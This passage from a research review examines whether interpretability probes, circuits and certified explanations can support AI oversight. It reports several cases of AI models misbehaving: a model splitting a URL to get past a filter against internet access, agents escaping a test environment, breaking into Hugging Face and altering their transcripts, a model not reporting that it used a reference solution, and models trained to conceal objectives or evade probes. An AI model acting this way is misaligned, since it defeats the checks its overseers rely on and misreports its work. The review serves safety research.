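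*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) checked for this kind of failure while using probes to reduce false statements by Gemma 3 12B. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims, the model tried to correct or retract them, and another set rewarded good corrections. The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors on its own, 35 from the effect of corrections on the text that followed, and 13 from the corrections themselves.

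The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer on its own, against 63.6 for the original, so it did not reduce its errors by making fewer claims. The reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, though Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might still teach a model to evade them. The same AI grader helped to label the training data and judged the results, so any blind spots it had would affect both. The team audited its judgements by hand.

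Both teams work at Goodfire, which develops these training methods. Fel and colleagues call their monitoring results "largely favorable" but say it is an open question whether they hold for frontier models and training runs. Longer training can change the result. After 400 updates through the probe, one original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, which means it usually rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. The harmfulness results come from one run per setting, so it is unclear how much chance affected them.

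### Why the findings differ

The results of *The Obfuscation Atlas* and the Goodfire experiments are more alike than their summaries suggest, because in both, an old probe could fail while a new one trained on the same behaviour worked well. Fel and colleagues count a concept as monitorable if some suitable probe can still find it, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues test whether the existing detector still detects the deception. An auditor needs labelled examples of the behaviour to train a new probe. If nobody suspects the behaviour, there will be no examples, and the auditor may have only the old detector's negative result to rely on.

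The probes also had different purposes. Those that failed in the coding task were meant to detect deception in general, and hardcoding was a new case for them. The probe for the forbidden file was built from examples of the model opening forbidden files, so it did not have to generalise as far.

The experiments also differed in how easily the model could earn a high reward honestly. In the number game, the target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model could learn to find it without opening the file. In the coding run that measured changes in representations, a penalty on long answers made hardcoding the strategy with the highest reward. If honest answers earn less than deceptive ones, the detector penalty has to make up the difference before honesty earns more. Fel and colleagues also cite studies in which models trained against a probe learned to evade it.

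These explanations fit the published results, but nobody has tested them by changing one factor at a time across the two sets of experiments. Such a test could use the same probe in both environments and vary only the reward for honest answers.

### What a filter achieves

Suppose a check passes 95% of good models and wrongly passes 5% of bad ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 candidates.

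| | Half are bad | 99% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good models that pass | 4,750 of 5,000 | 95 of 100 |
| Bad models that pass | 250 of 5,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Share of passing models that are bad | 5% | 84% |

The check is equally accurate in both columns. In the second column, bad models are so common that the ones it misses outnumber the good ones. The check still helps, since 99% of all the models are bad but only 84% of those that pass are. Even so, a developer who trusted every pass would usually be wrong.

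In odds, the rule is

odds that a passing model is good = odds before the check × (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models)

Good models pass this check 95% of the time and bad models pass it 5% of the time, so a good model is 19 times as likely to pass. Training against the check can shrink that ratio. If bad models also learn to pass 95% of the time, the ratio falls to 1 and a pass is no evidence that a model is good.

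MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, uses this rule to argue for filtering. In his example, 10% of candidates are good, and the check passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones, so half of the models that pass are good. If the developer trained against the check instead, MacDermott expects that only about 10% of the resulting models would be good, because training would turn detectable faults into undetectable ones. This second figure is his judgement and doesn't follow from the assumptions. He accepts that filtering does little if good models are rare and the check is weak. For example, if 1% of candidates are good and the check passes them only twice as often as bad ones, about 2% of passing models are good.

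A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, points out that training on a check could also make more of the models good. If 99% of candidates are bad and the first check in this section is used only as a filter, 16% of the models that pass are good. If training on the check made it useless but raised the share of good models from 1% to 50%, the developer would be better off training on it, but would have no way to tell which models were good. Whether training ever improves models that much is an empirical question.

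According to the reply, candidates also may not be independent. A developer's models usually share data, methods and designers, so repeated failures suggest that the whole approach is bad. Suppose the developer initially considers the table's two columns equally likely. If the first model passes, the chance that it is bad is about 13%. If five models fail and the sixth passes the same check, the chance that the sixth is bad is about 63%.

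Filtering can also become a slow form of training if the developer uses each failure to decide what to change next, because those changes adapt later candidates to the check. MacDermott agrees that real validation often works this way, but argues that developers overfit to validation results much less than to training data.

### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Mowshowitz (2025) argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train on how a model reached its output or on what an interpretability tool finds in that process, because they need those tools as an independent check for misbehaviour. Under this ban, developers would train only on the final output. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier version of the argument: "Optimizing against an interpreted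 thought optimizes against interpretability."

Byrnes thinks this is right for language models but sees a possible exception for systems whose reward cannot directly change the part the tool reads. He suggests the human brain is such a system, because it stores and updates beliefs separately from desires. A person's reward system can respond to the belief that a friend is suffering without rewriting the belief. Byrnes later added that the reward could still reinforce hidden deception if it arose by chance. The changed text in *The Obfuscation Atlas* is a comparable problem, since a reward cannot adjust the activations behind an answer but can make an evasive answer more common.

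Goodfire's *Intentional Design*, by contrast, proposes using interpretability to predict what a model would learn from each piece of data and to change what it learns. Lower costs may also tempt developers to use interpretability in training. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for 300 training steps and estimate that an AI grader with web search would have cost $344,000.

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, defends research on training with model internals without claiming that the methods are safe to use in frontier models. He points out that all alignment training relies on imperfect measures, including people's ratings of a model's answers. He sees no reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. He argues that the harm depends on how easily a model can evade the measure compared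 with learning what the developer intended, so a probe does not have to be impossible to evade if honest behaviour is easier to learn than evasion.

The experiments partly support him. In a simplified network, Fel and colleagues blocked the direction that represented an unwanted concept and showed mathematically how the concept returns along a new direction. The more the concept would reduce the remaining errors on the task, the faster it returns. In the lender's case, a model would therefore be under more pressure to represent ethnicity in a new form if ethnicity helped predict repayment.

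Nanda worries more about methods that keep retraining the probe, because they might produce models that no probe can read. The simplified network behaved somewhat like this. When the researchers updated the block every 20 steps or less often, the concept returned in a form a linear probe could read. When they updated it every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe found almost nothing, but a more flexible probe recovered the concept almost perfectly. But linear probes still worked on the language models trained against harmfulness, and more flexible probes raised the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04.

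One critic who commented on Nanda's essay wants developers to keep interpretability tools as a held-out test, used to judge models but never to train them. Nanda calls this the strongest concern about training with these tools, but replies that nobody has yet shown that they are good enough to serve as a test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, that developers train on some measures and reserve others for evaluation. This works only if the reserved measures do not fail together with the ones used in training. A probe for the same concept in a neighbouring layer may be a poor reserve, because when Fel and colleagues trained through a probe in layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards.

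Keeping a test out of training is also difficult, as developers have found with the reasoning that models write before they answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training this reasoning to "look nice". Yet Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal. OpenAI made a similar mistake in 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's report. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that, even without such errors, training on outputs alone can make the reasoning look safer than it is.

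### From probes to graphs

None of these experiments trained a model against an attribution graph. The nearest is a test in which Fel and colleagues penalised an image classifier for relying on a concept, whether or not it represented the concept. The classifier had to tell land birds from water birds, but every land bird in the training set appeared on land and every water bird on water. It could therefore get every training image right by looking only at the background. One version of the penalty was the square of

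(effect of the background direction on the output) × (activation along that direction)

The weight of an edge in an attribution graph is also a product of two factors. The penalty is zero if either factor is zero, so the classifier could lower it by no longer using the background or by no longer representing it. The classifier stopped representing the background under this penalty, but with a penalty on the first factor alone, it still represented the background and only stopped using it. Both penalties improved the classifier, raising accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 51.6% to at least 93%.

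When the researchers kept penalising the original direction, the model's representation of the background shifted to another direction that the penalty did not cover. Recalculating the direction often enough to track this shift raised accuracy on the hardest combination from about 85% to 95%. A penalty on edges from a fixed transcoder feature could have the same weakness, because the feature would keep its old direction while the model's representation of the concept moved.

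Retraining the transcoder is less certain to work than retraining a probe. Labelled examples direct a new probe to the concept, but a transcoder learns without labels, so a concept in an unusual form might end up spread over several features or in the error nodes. Other learned tools can develop blind spots too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They became worse at reporting a hidden concept when the other model constantly represented it during this training.

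A graph may also be easier to fool than a probe. If a model splits a cause across twenty features, a probe that adds up their effects can still detect it, but pruning can remove all twenty from the graph. But a graph offers checks that a single probe score does not, such as the size of the error nodes and the total influence removed by pruning.

Pruning either keeps or removes each node, so the node count has no useful gradient for training. A developer would have to use the count as a reward or a filter, or replace it with a smoother measure such as the penalty on the bird classifier. If the probe results also hold for graphs, a reward or filter should damage the graph less than a smooth penalty in the loss.

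The developer would also have to define what counts as a clean graph, and size is not necessarily a good measure. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared two versions of a 12-layer language model, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes. The task was to complete sentences with the right name. When a circuit had to reproduce less than 85% of the behaviour, the ordinary model seemed to need fewer connections. At 90% or more, the ordinary model needed more. A filter that kept the model with the smaller circuit could therefore pick either model, depending on the threshold the developer chose.

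Even models designed to have simple circuits need a separate test of faithfulness. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models with most of their connections removed, whose circuits are small and more faithful than earlier ones of similar detail. A circuit passes a strict test of faithfulness if the model's behaviour stays the same when every node outside the circuit is given any value that the node takes on ordinary text. The circuits passed this test for some tasks but not others.

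## What robustness certificates for explanations guarantee

A robustness certificate is a proof that an output stays the same under every change of a stated kind, up to a stated size. A test, even a strict one, shows only that an explanation held up in the cases someone tried. The kind and size of change make up the threat model, and the proof covers nothing outside it. Researchers have produced certificates for circuits, gradients and explanations of graph neural networks, each with a different threat model.

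### Randomised smoothing

Many certificates rely on randomised smoothing, a technique first used for classifiers. To classify a picture, a program adds random noise to it many times, runs the classifier on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If someone alters the picture slightly, the noisy copies stay much the same on average, so the vote can shift only a little. A small alteration might reverse a vote of 51% to 49%, but not one of 95% to 5%. The margin therefore determines a radius, the size up to which a change provably cannot alter the majority.

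The method works without knowledge of the classifier's internals. It needs many runs, and it has a small chance of error because it estimates the vote shares from a sample.

### Voting on the parts of a circuit

*Certified Circuits*, by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, applies this idea to the data from which researchers extract a circuit. Those data are examples of one behaviour, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles, and replacing a few of them can change the circuit. The method deletes each example with probability p_del, extracts a circuit from the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. Each run is a vote on every component, which may be a neuron or a connection. With a threshold τ, there are three outcomes:

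- The component is in if more than a share τ of the runs include it.
- It is out if more than a share τ of the runs exclude it.
- Otherwise the method abstains.

The certified circuit contains only the components that are in. The radius r counts how many examples someone may add, remove or replace:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. To see where this comes from, suppose someone replaces r examples. In any run, the random deletions remove all r of them with probability p_del^r, and the run then gives the same result as it would have without the edits. The edits can therefore change at most a share 1 − p_del^r of the votes. A component that had more than τ still has a majority if

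τ − (1 − p_del^r) ≥ 1/2, or p_del^r ≥ 1.5 − τ

Solving for r gives the formula. If τ and p_del are both 0.9, then p_del^r must be at least 0.6. Four edits give 0.9⁴ = 0.656 and five give 0.9⁵ = 0.590, so the largest r is 4. In the worst case, four edits reduce a 90% vote to about 56%, and a fifth would reduce it to 49%.

A higher p_del gives a larger radius but leaves less data for each run. When p_del is 0.9, each run uses on average only five of 50 photographs.

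The paper states that the certified circuit stays exactly the same within this radius, but its proof shows only that no component's majority vote can flip between in and out. A component whose vote falls from 91% to 57% keeps its majority but drops below the 90% threshold, so a new extraction would abstain and leave it out. An abstained component could also rise above the threshold and enter the circuit. With both settings at 0.9, even a unanimous vote could not guarantee that a component stays in after a single edit, because one edit can change a tenth of the votes.

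### Smaller and more accurate circuits

Anani and colleagues tested the method on ResNet and ViT image classifiers and on GPT-2 small. They switched off everything outside the circuit and measured accuracy. The table shows the best accuracy across all circuit sizes, with the share of components in the circuit in brackets.

| Model and test | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
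| ResNet-101, ordinary photographs | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ResNet-101, photographs that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than task | 100% | 100% (4%) | 100% (1%) |
| GPT-2 small, same task with distracting text | 100% | 100% (4%) | 100% (0.8%) |

The paper's headline figures are up to 56% higher accuracy and up to 80% fewer components. The accuracy figure is the relative gain from 60% to 94%, and the component figure is the drop from 4% to 0.8% of GPT-2's connections. On ViT, the best accuracy was within about two percentage points of that of ordinary circuits.

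The gains on ResNet do not show that the circuits are faithful to the model. Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on pictures of that class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%. The full model recognises 7% of the photographs that fool classifiers, so a circuit that recognises 94% of them is not reproducing what the model does with them.

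The radius for the image classifiers was one edit because each class had only 50 photographs. In tests with 1,000 photographs per class, certified circuits with a radius of 59 still beat ordinary ones.

On GPT-2, the radius ranged from 8 to 59 edits, but the largest values depend on tiny samples. For the greater-than task, the method deleted each of 100 prompts with probability 0.99, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none in about 37% of runs. A component can win 95% of the votes only if the program also selects it in most of the empty runs, so the 59-edit certificate may partly reflect how the program handles an empty sample. The name task used a deletion probability of 0.95, which leaves five prompts on average and almost never none. Its radius was 8 or 9.

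Abstention can also remove what an auditor is looking for. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified components responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the abstained ones responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues regard hands and wrists as spurious cues and count the removal of these components as an improvement. But if the classifier uses wrists to recognise watches, a faithful explanation should include them. In the loan model, a feature for foreign surnames might affect only a few applications, so its votes could be split and the certified circuit would omit it. An auditor should therefore ask to see the abstained components too.

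On ResNet-101, 1,000 runs took only 2.4 seconds per class, compared with one second for a single run, because the program computes each photograph's scores once and reuses them.

### Proving that a circuit matches the model

Voting shows that an extraction method gives consistent results, but it doesn't compare the circuit with the model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) makes that comparison using neural network verification. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a description of forbidden outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the range leads to a forbidden output. It usually does this by calculating limits on the value of every neuron over the whole range.

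A verifier checks one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit and the full model into a single network. Both halves receive the same input z, and the parts outside the circuit have fixed values in the circuit's half. The verifier then has to prove that

|circuit(z) − model(z)| ≤ δ

for every z within a small distance of the chosen images, where δ is the tolerance.

The choice of fixed values can affect the result, so a second version of the proof covers a range of values. The circuit processes one image, while the parts outside it take the values they would have for any other input in the range.

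To find a circuit, the program starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. It removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance. Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same search using a check that takes less computation and tests the circuit only on sampled inputs. The table gives averages for the first version of the proof.

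| Images | Components in the network | Circuit size, sampling | Circuit size, proof | Sampled circuits that hold over the whole range | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Digits | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

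All the proven circuits hold over the whole range because the search accepts only circuits that do. Most of the sampled circuits exceeded the tolerance under some small change to the pixels of the chosen images, even though they had passed the check on sampled inputs. The sampled search took less than a second.

The proofs take a lot of computation even for these small networks, and each one covers only the neighbourhood of three images. Some of the circuits also explain little because they include nearly all the components. With the second version of the proof, the average CIFAR-10 circuit contained 65.6 of the 72 components and took 90 minutes to find. Circuits found with zeros or averages were about as large, so the proof was not the reason for the circuits' size.

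A circuit that matches the model can still contain unnecessary parts. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which a network combines its parts by XOR and should output x₂. One circuit that does this has one part that carries x₂ and two that both carry x₁ and cancel each other. Removing any one part gives wrong answers, so all three seem essential, but the circuit still works if the cancelling pair is removed together.

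Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail, the one-by-one search cannot leave unneeded parts of this kind in the final circuit. This condition holds if both versions of the proof are required at once and the values allowed outside the circuit are varied enough.

The program also calculates a minimum size for any faithful circuit. It looks for groups of up to three components whose removal makes the full model fail the check. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each group, so the minimum is the size of the smallest set that does. Some circuits in the digit experiments were exactly that size, which proves that no smaller circuit would have passed.

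### Added and removed edges

For graph neural networks, the main threat is an attacker who edits the input graph. Li and colleagues changed up to 70% of an explanation by changing two edges. They assumed that the attacker knows which edges the explainer selected and what quantity it minimises, but not its parameters or how it was trained. Finding the best edges to change is computationally intractable in general, so their methods score the possible changes and make the most promising ones.

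Switching to another explainer is not a dependable defence. The same two-edge changes altered half of the explanation from a different type of explainer. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) studied an attacker with full access and found that changes designed to fool PGExplainer also disrupted three other explainers, including GNNExplainer.

Much of the same team then developed a certified defence called XGNNCert. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first of its kind. A hash function sorts all possible edges into, for example, 70 groups. The program then builds one subgraph from the input graph's edges in each group, so changing one edge affects only one subgraph.

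These subgraphs have too few edges to explain anything. The program therefore adds all possible edges from about 30% of the other groups, whether or not those edges exist in the input. An attacker who changes the input's edges cannot alter the added ones, because they depend only on the list of nodes. Without the added edges, the share of selected edges that were correct fell from about 73% to 5% on one data set.

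The model then classifies each subgraph. Each subgraph whose classification matches the majority votes for the edges that the explainer scores highest in it, and the edges with the most votes form the final explanation. Changing an edge affects only one subgraph, so it can at most remove one vote from a correct edge and add one to a competing edge. M changes can therefore reduce a lead by at most 2M votes, so a lead of 13 votes is safe against six changes. The same reasoning applies to the model's prediction, which is also decided by majority vote.

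This guarantee holds with certainty because the program counts every subgraph instead of drawing a random sample. On artificial graphs where the correct explanation has five edges, the guarantee covered an average of up to 6.2 changes, but it ensured only that at least two correct edges stayed in the explanation, so three of the five edges shown could still be wrong.

When an actual attack changed two edges, at most 7.4% of XGNNCert's explanatory edges changed, far below this worst case. The figure was 48% to 84% for V-InfoR, an earlier defence without a guarantee.

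The protection reduces accuracy somewhat even when nobody attacks. With 70 groups, the share of correct edges fell from 74% to 73% on the artificial graphs, but from 55% to 47% on one set of molecules and from 53% to 37% on another. The explainer also has to run once for each group.

The proof assumes that the attacker cannot add nodes. This is reasonable for a molecule but not for a social network, where anyone can open new accounts. A new node creates possible edges in many groups at once, so it would change the filler in many subgraphs and break the limit of one vote per change. A Sybil attack could therefore get around the certificate.

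### Changes to the weights

The certificates described so far treat the model's weights as fixed, but its owner can change them. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) presents a certificate for gradient-based explanations that covers small changes to the weights. It assumes that no weight changes by more than a fraction γ of its original magnitude.

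The method replaces each weight with the range of values it can take and calculates the resulting range of the gradient. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, so the gradient is 6. If each weight can change by up to 2.5%, the gradient must lie between 1.95 × 2.925 = 5.70 and 2.05 × 3.075 = 6.30. If every gradient in that range differs enough from the one an attacker wants, no permitted change to the weights can produce the attacker's explanation.

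The calculated range widens as a network gets deeper and when large terms cancel. Three terms of +10, −10 and +1 add up to 1, but if each can vary by 2.5%, the sum can lie between 0.475 and 1.525. For ordinary networks, the ranges were usually too wide to prove anything, even where known attacks failed. Wicker and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep the ranges narrow, which makes the networks behave more like linear functions.

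On small medical images, Wicker and colleagues could then certify for many inputs that changing each weight by up to 2.5% would not move the explanation to a corner of the picture. Accuracy fell by 5% for skin conditions and 3% for chest X-rays. They say that they cannot guarantee anything beyond the 2.5% range, and that some classifier with a corrupted gradient will always exist there.

Ordinary retraining can easily move a model outside such a range. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested this with counterfactual explanations, which serve as advice to the people affected. The advice is robust if it still works after the model changes. They trained small classifiers on four data sets and tested eight methods of generating advice against 1,000 altered models per data set. Some of these models had small changes to their weights, while others were retrained or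 had a different network design.

One method, APΔS, certifies its advice against small random weight changes with a chosen level of confidence. On breast cancer data, 94% of its advice survived such changes, but only 11% survived retraining from a new random start. Small weight changes altered 0.95% of the models' predictions on average, while a new random start altered 4.6%. On two of the other data sets, about 95% of the advice survived across all kinds of change.

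Another method, RNCE, certifies that its advice holds under every change to the model's weights within a small range. At least 97.9% of its advice also held after retraining and redesign. The certificate does not cover such changes, so Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this result to how they retrained the models.

An auditor could use a weight certificate to check a model that the developer has fine-tuned since an earlier audit. The auditor would need both versions to confirm that every weight had stayed within the certified range.

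### Why a stable explanation can still be wrong

The table compares the threat models. The guarantee for circuit components holds with 99.9% confidence.

| What may change | By how much | What stays the same | Scale of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples used to extract a circuit | 1 to 59 examples | No component switches between in and out | GPT-2 small and standard image classifiers |
| The input, or values outside the circuit | Within a small range around chosen images | The circuit's output stays close to the model's | Networks with 8 to 72 components |
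| Edges of the input graph | About 6 edges in one data set | The prediction and at least 2 of 5 correct edges | Artificial graphs and molecules |
| Weights, with a gradient explanation | Up to 2.5% each | The gradient stays away from the attacker's target | Small networks trained for certification |
| Weights, with a counterfactual explanation | Within a small range | The advice still reverses the decision | Networks with two layers of 32 units |

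An explanation can be stable without being true. Like the SuperTrust ranking, an extraction method that returned the same circuit for any data would be perfectly robust but useless. It would get a unanimous vote on every component and the largest possible radius.

Voting also preserves any error that affects every example. If an extraction method always underrates a real cause, each run leaves that cause out and the certificate lists it as excluded. Deleting some of the photographs might not restore the connection scores that CircuitBreaker lowers, so the certificate could confirm the altered graph. Anani and colleagues did not test models trained to mislead.

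A certificate against weight changes can also protect a misleading explanation. The loan model that Anders and colleagues altered is linear, so its gradient is the same for every applicant. If each weight can change by up to 2.5%, the slopes for income and tax stay at least 400 times as steep as the slope for gender, so gender looks irrelevant throughout that range. The certificate would correctly guarantee that the explanation is stable, but the alteration had already made that explanation misleading.

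Certifying a wider range of model changes could not solve this problem for ordinary gradients. Anders and colleagues' theorem implies that a certificate covering every change that leaves the model's real decisions the same would be false.

Two models can make the same decisions through different mechanisms, and a correct graph of their internals should show the difference. A certificate guaranteeing that such models get the same graph would therefore be undesirable. The auditor needs proof that the graph matches the model being audited.

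The proofs by Hadad and colleagues hold even if the developer trained the model to mislead, because the verifier works with the model's actual weights. But they establish only that the circuit gives nearly the same output as the model on inputs close to the chosen images. A developer could still train a model so that a harmless-looking circuit is enough to match its output on those inputs, while other components respond to a trigger that appears in none of them. The proofs also don't check whether the labels on the circuit's components are right.

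## How far oversight can rely on interpretability tools

Researchers have not yet certified an explanation of any language model as large as the ones companies now release, so the people who oversee these models have to work with tools that can mislead them. A misleading result may waste a few hours if researchers treat it as a lead to investigate, but it can lead a company to release a dangerous model if overseers take it as evidence that the model is safe.

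Positive findings are also easier to check than negative ones. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. If a graph traces a loan refusal to a feature for foreign surnames, an auditor can change the surname on the application and see whether the decision changes. A graph without that feature suggests no experiment, and the feature can be missing because a cause was split or a step was skipped.

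### Leads and investigations

Gaming does the least harm when researchers use a tool to find things to check. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5, described in its *System Card* (2026), include several examples. Anthropic trained probes for concerns such as dishonesty, cheating and awareness of being tested. It then gave an AI investigator a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates activations into short text descriptions.

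In one test, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter blocked its first attempt to open a web address. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable. Its next command split the address into fragments to get past the filter. The tool described the activations on those fragments as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". The trick is visible in the command itself, so a reader can confirm it without relying on the tool's description.

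In another case, a probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model had used a reference solution from a project's history and didn't mention this in its final report. The label "boredom" described the problem poorly, but the flag was useful because a reviewer could read the transcript. Anthropic warns that the translation tool can hallucinate, and that a description shows only which concepts the model associates with its situation, not whether it acts on them.

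Investigators of an incident already know that something went wrong, so an explanation that shows no problem is unlikely to convince them otherwise, but it can still point them to the wrong cause. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

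According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the investigators' evidence was a message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators could not query the main model, and METR's report does not mention interpretability.

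Henry argues that someone should have been able to look inside the model, but the transcripts would have limited that evidence too. Investigators reconstruct activations afterwards by feeding the recorded text back into the model, so an altered transcript produces activations for the altered text. They need either activations saved at the time or a record that the agents cannot edit.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Interpretability is a natural way to investigate whether the models believed those instructions. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such investigations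 often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

No tool can explain a transcript that nobody examines. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which the company discovered while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found no other case as serious. An incident that left no such signs would have escaped the first scan, so Claude would not have reviewed it.

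### Monitoring deployed models

Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to focus on the approach behind attribution graphs, which is to break models into interpretable components and describe how they interact. It now prioritises work that could improve safety within 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

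Anthropic wants such monitors because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A monitor that someone can evade is still worth having if it catches incidents that other defences miss. But it does harm if the developer relaxes those defences because the monitor raises no alarms. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood, so a developer has little basis for deciding how far it could safely relax its other defences.

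### Deciding whether to release a model

Gaming is more dangerous in a release decision, where a clean result counts in the model's favour. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that severe misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, on how it trained the models in question, and on an alignment assessment, which in its system cards includes tests of both behaviour and internals. It argues separately that other safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if the assessment is wrong. A misleading explanation would therefore weaken the argument without necessarily defeating it.

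An unfavourable internal finding does not necessarily stop a release either. Anthropic's analyses indicated that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions for a user while internally recognising that they were off-limits. The company released the model and rated the risk from misalignment as very low. It raised the rating to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents rather than to a finding from inside the model.

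Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that decisions about risk categories are "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them are good. Unless a threshold is fixed in advance, outsiders cannot tell how much a clean internal result contributed to a decision, or how much would change if the result were wrong.

Internal evidence also affects how far a developer can trust its other tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and its reasoning may not mention that it recognised the test. Anthropic therefore has an AI judge score what interpretability tools find in each test transcript. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a choice, compared with 36% for Claude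 Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

Gaming would be especially harmful here. If the figure fell, the model might be recognising fewer tests, or the tool might have become worse at detecting that recognition. In the second case, the developer would trust its behavioural tests more without good reason.

### Supplying a training signal

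Gaming is the biggest problem when a tool's output is used in training, because the training can teach the model to evade the tool. Anthropic ran its probes on every transcript during most of Mythos 5's post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It never used the scores directly as a training signal, but it sometimes fixed training problems that the probes had helped reveal. This puts much less pressure on the model to evade the probes than a penalty in the loss would, because people decide what to fix and can address the cause. But each fix favours models that the probes do not flag, so the probes are no longer a fully independent test of the finished model.

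### Blind audits

Blind auditing exercises test whether tools help people find a fault they haven't been told about. The organisers plant an unwanted behaviour in a model, and auditors try to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 with human teams. The model's objective was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and the organisers had trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective. In another exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors could not identify deliberately underperforming models from their inputs and outputs alone.

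Human teams cannot repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from fictional documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, some only by having them imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and others by also penalising confessions.

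The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It did this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using chat alone. The best tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0% without looking inside the model. They used another AI to write many varied inputs, such as texts for the model to continue. The table shows the average effect of the five tools that read or alter activations.

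| Source of the planted behaviour | Training not to confess | Success with internal tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Documents | Imitation and penalty | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Imitation | About 34% either way |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalty | 3.8 points lower |

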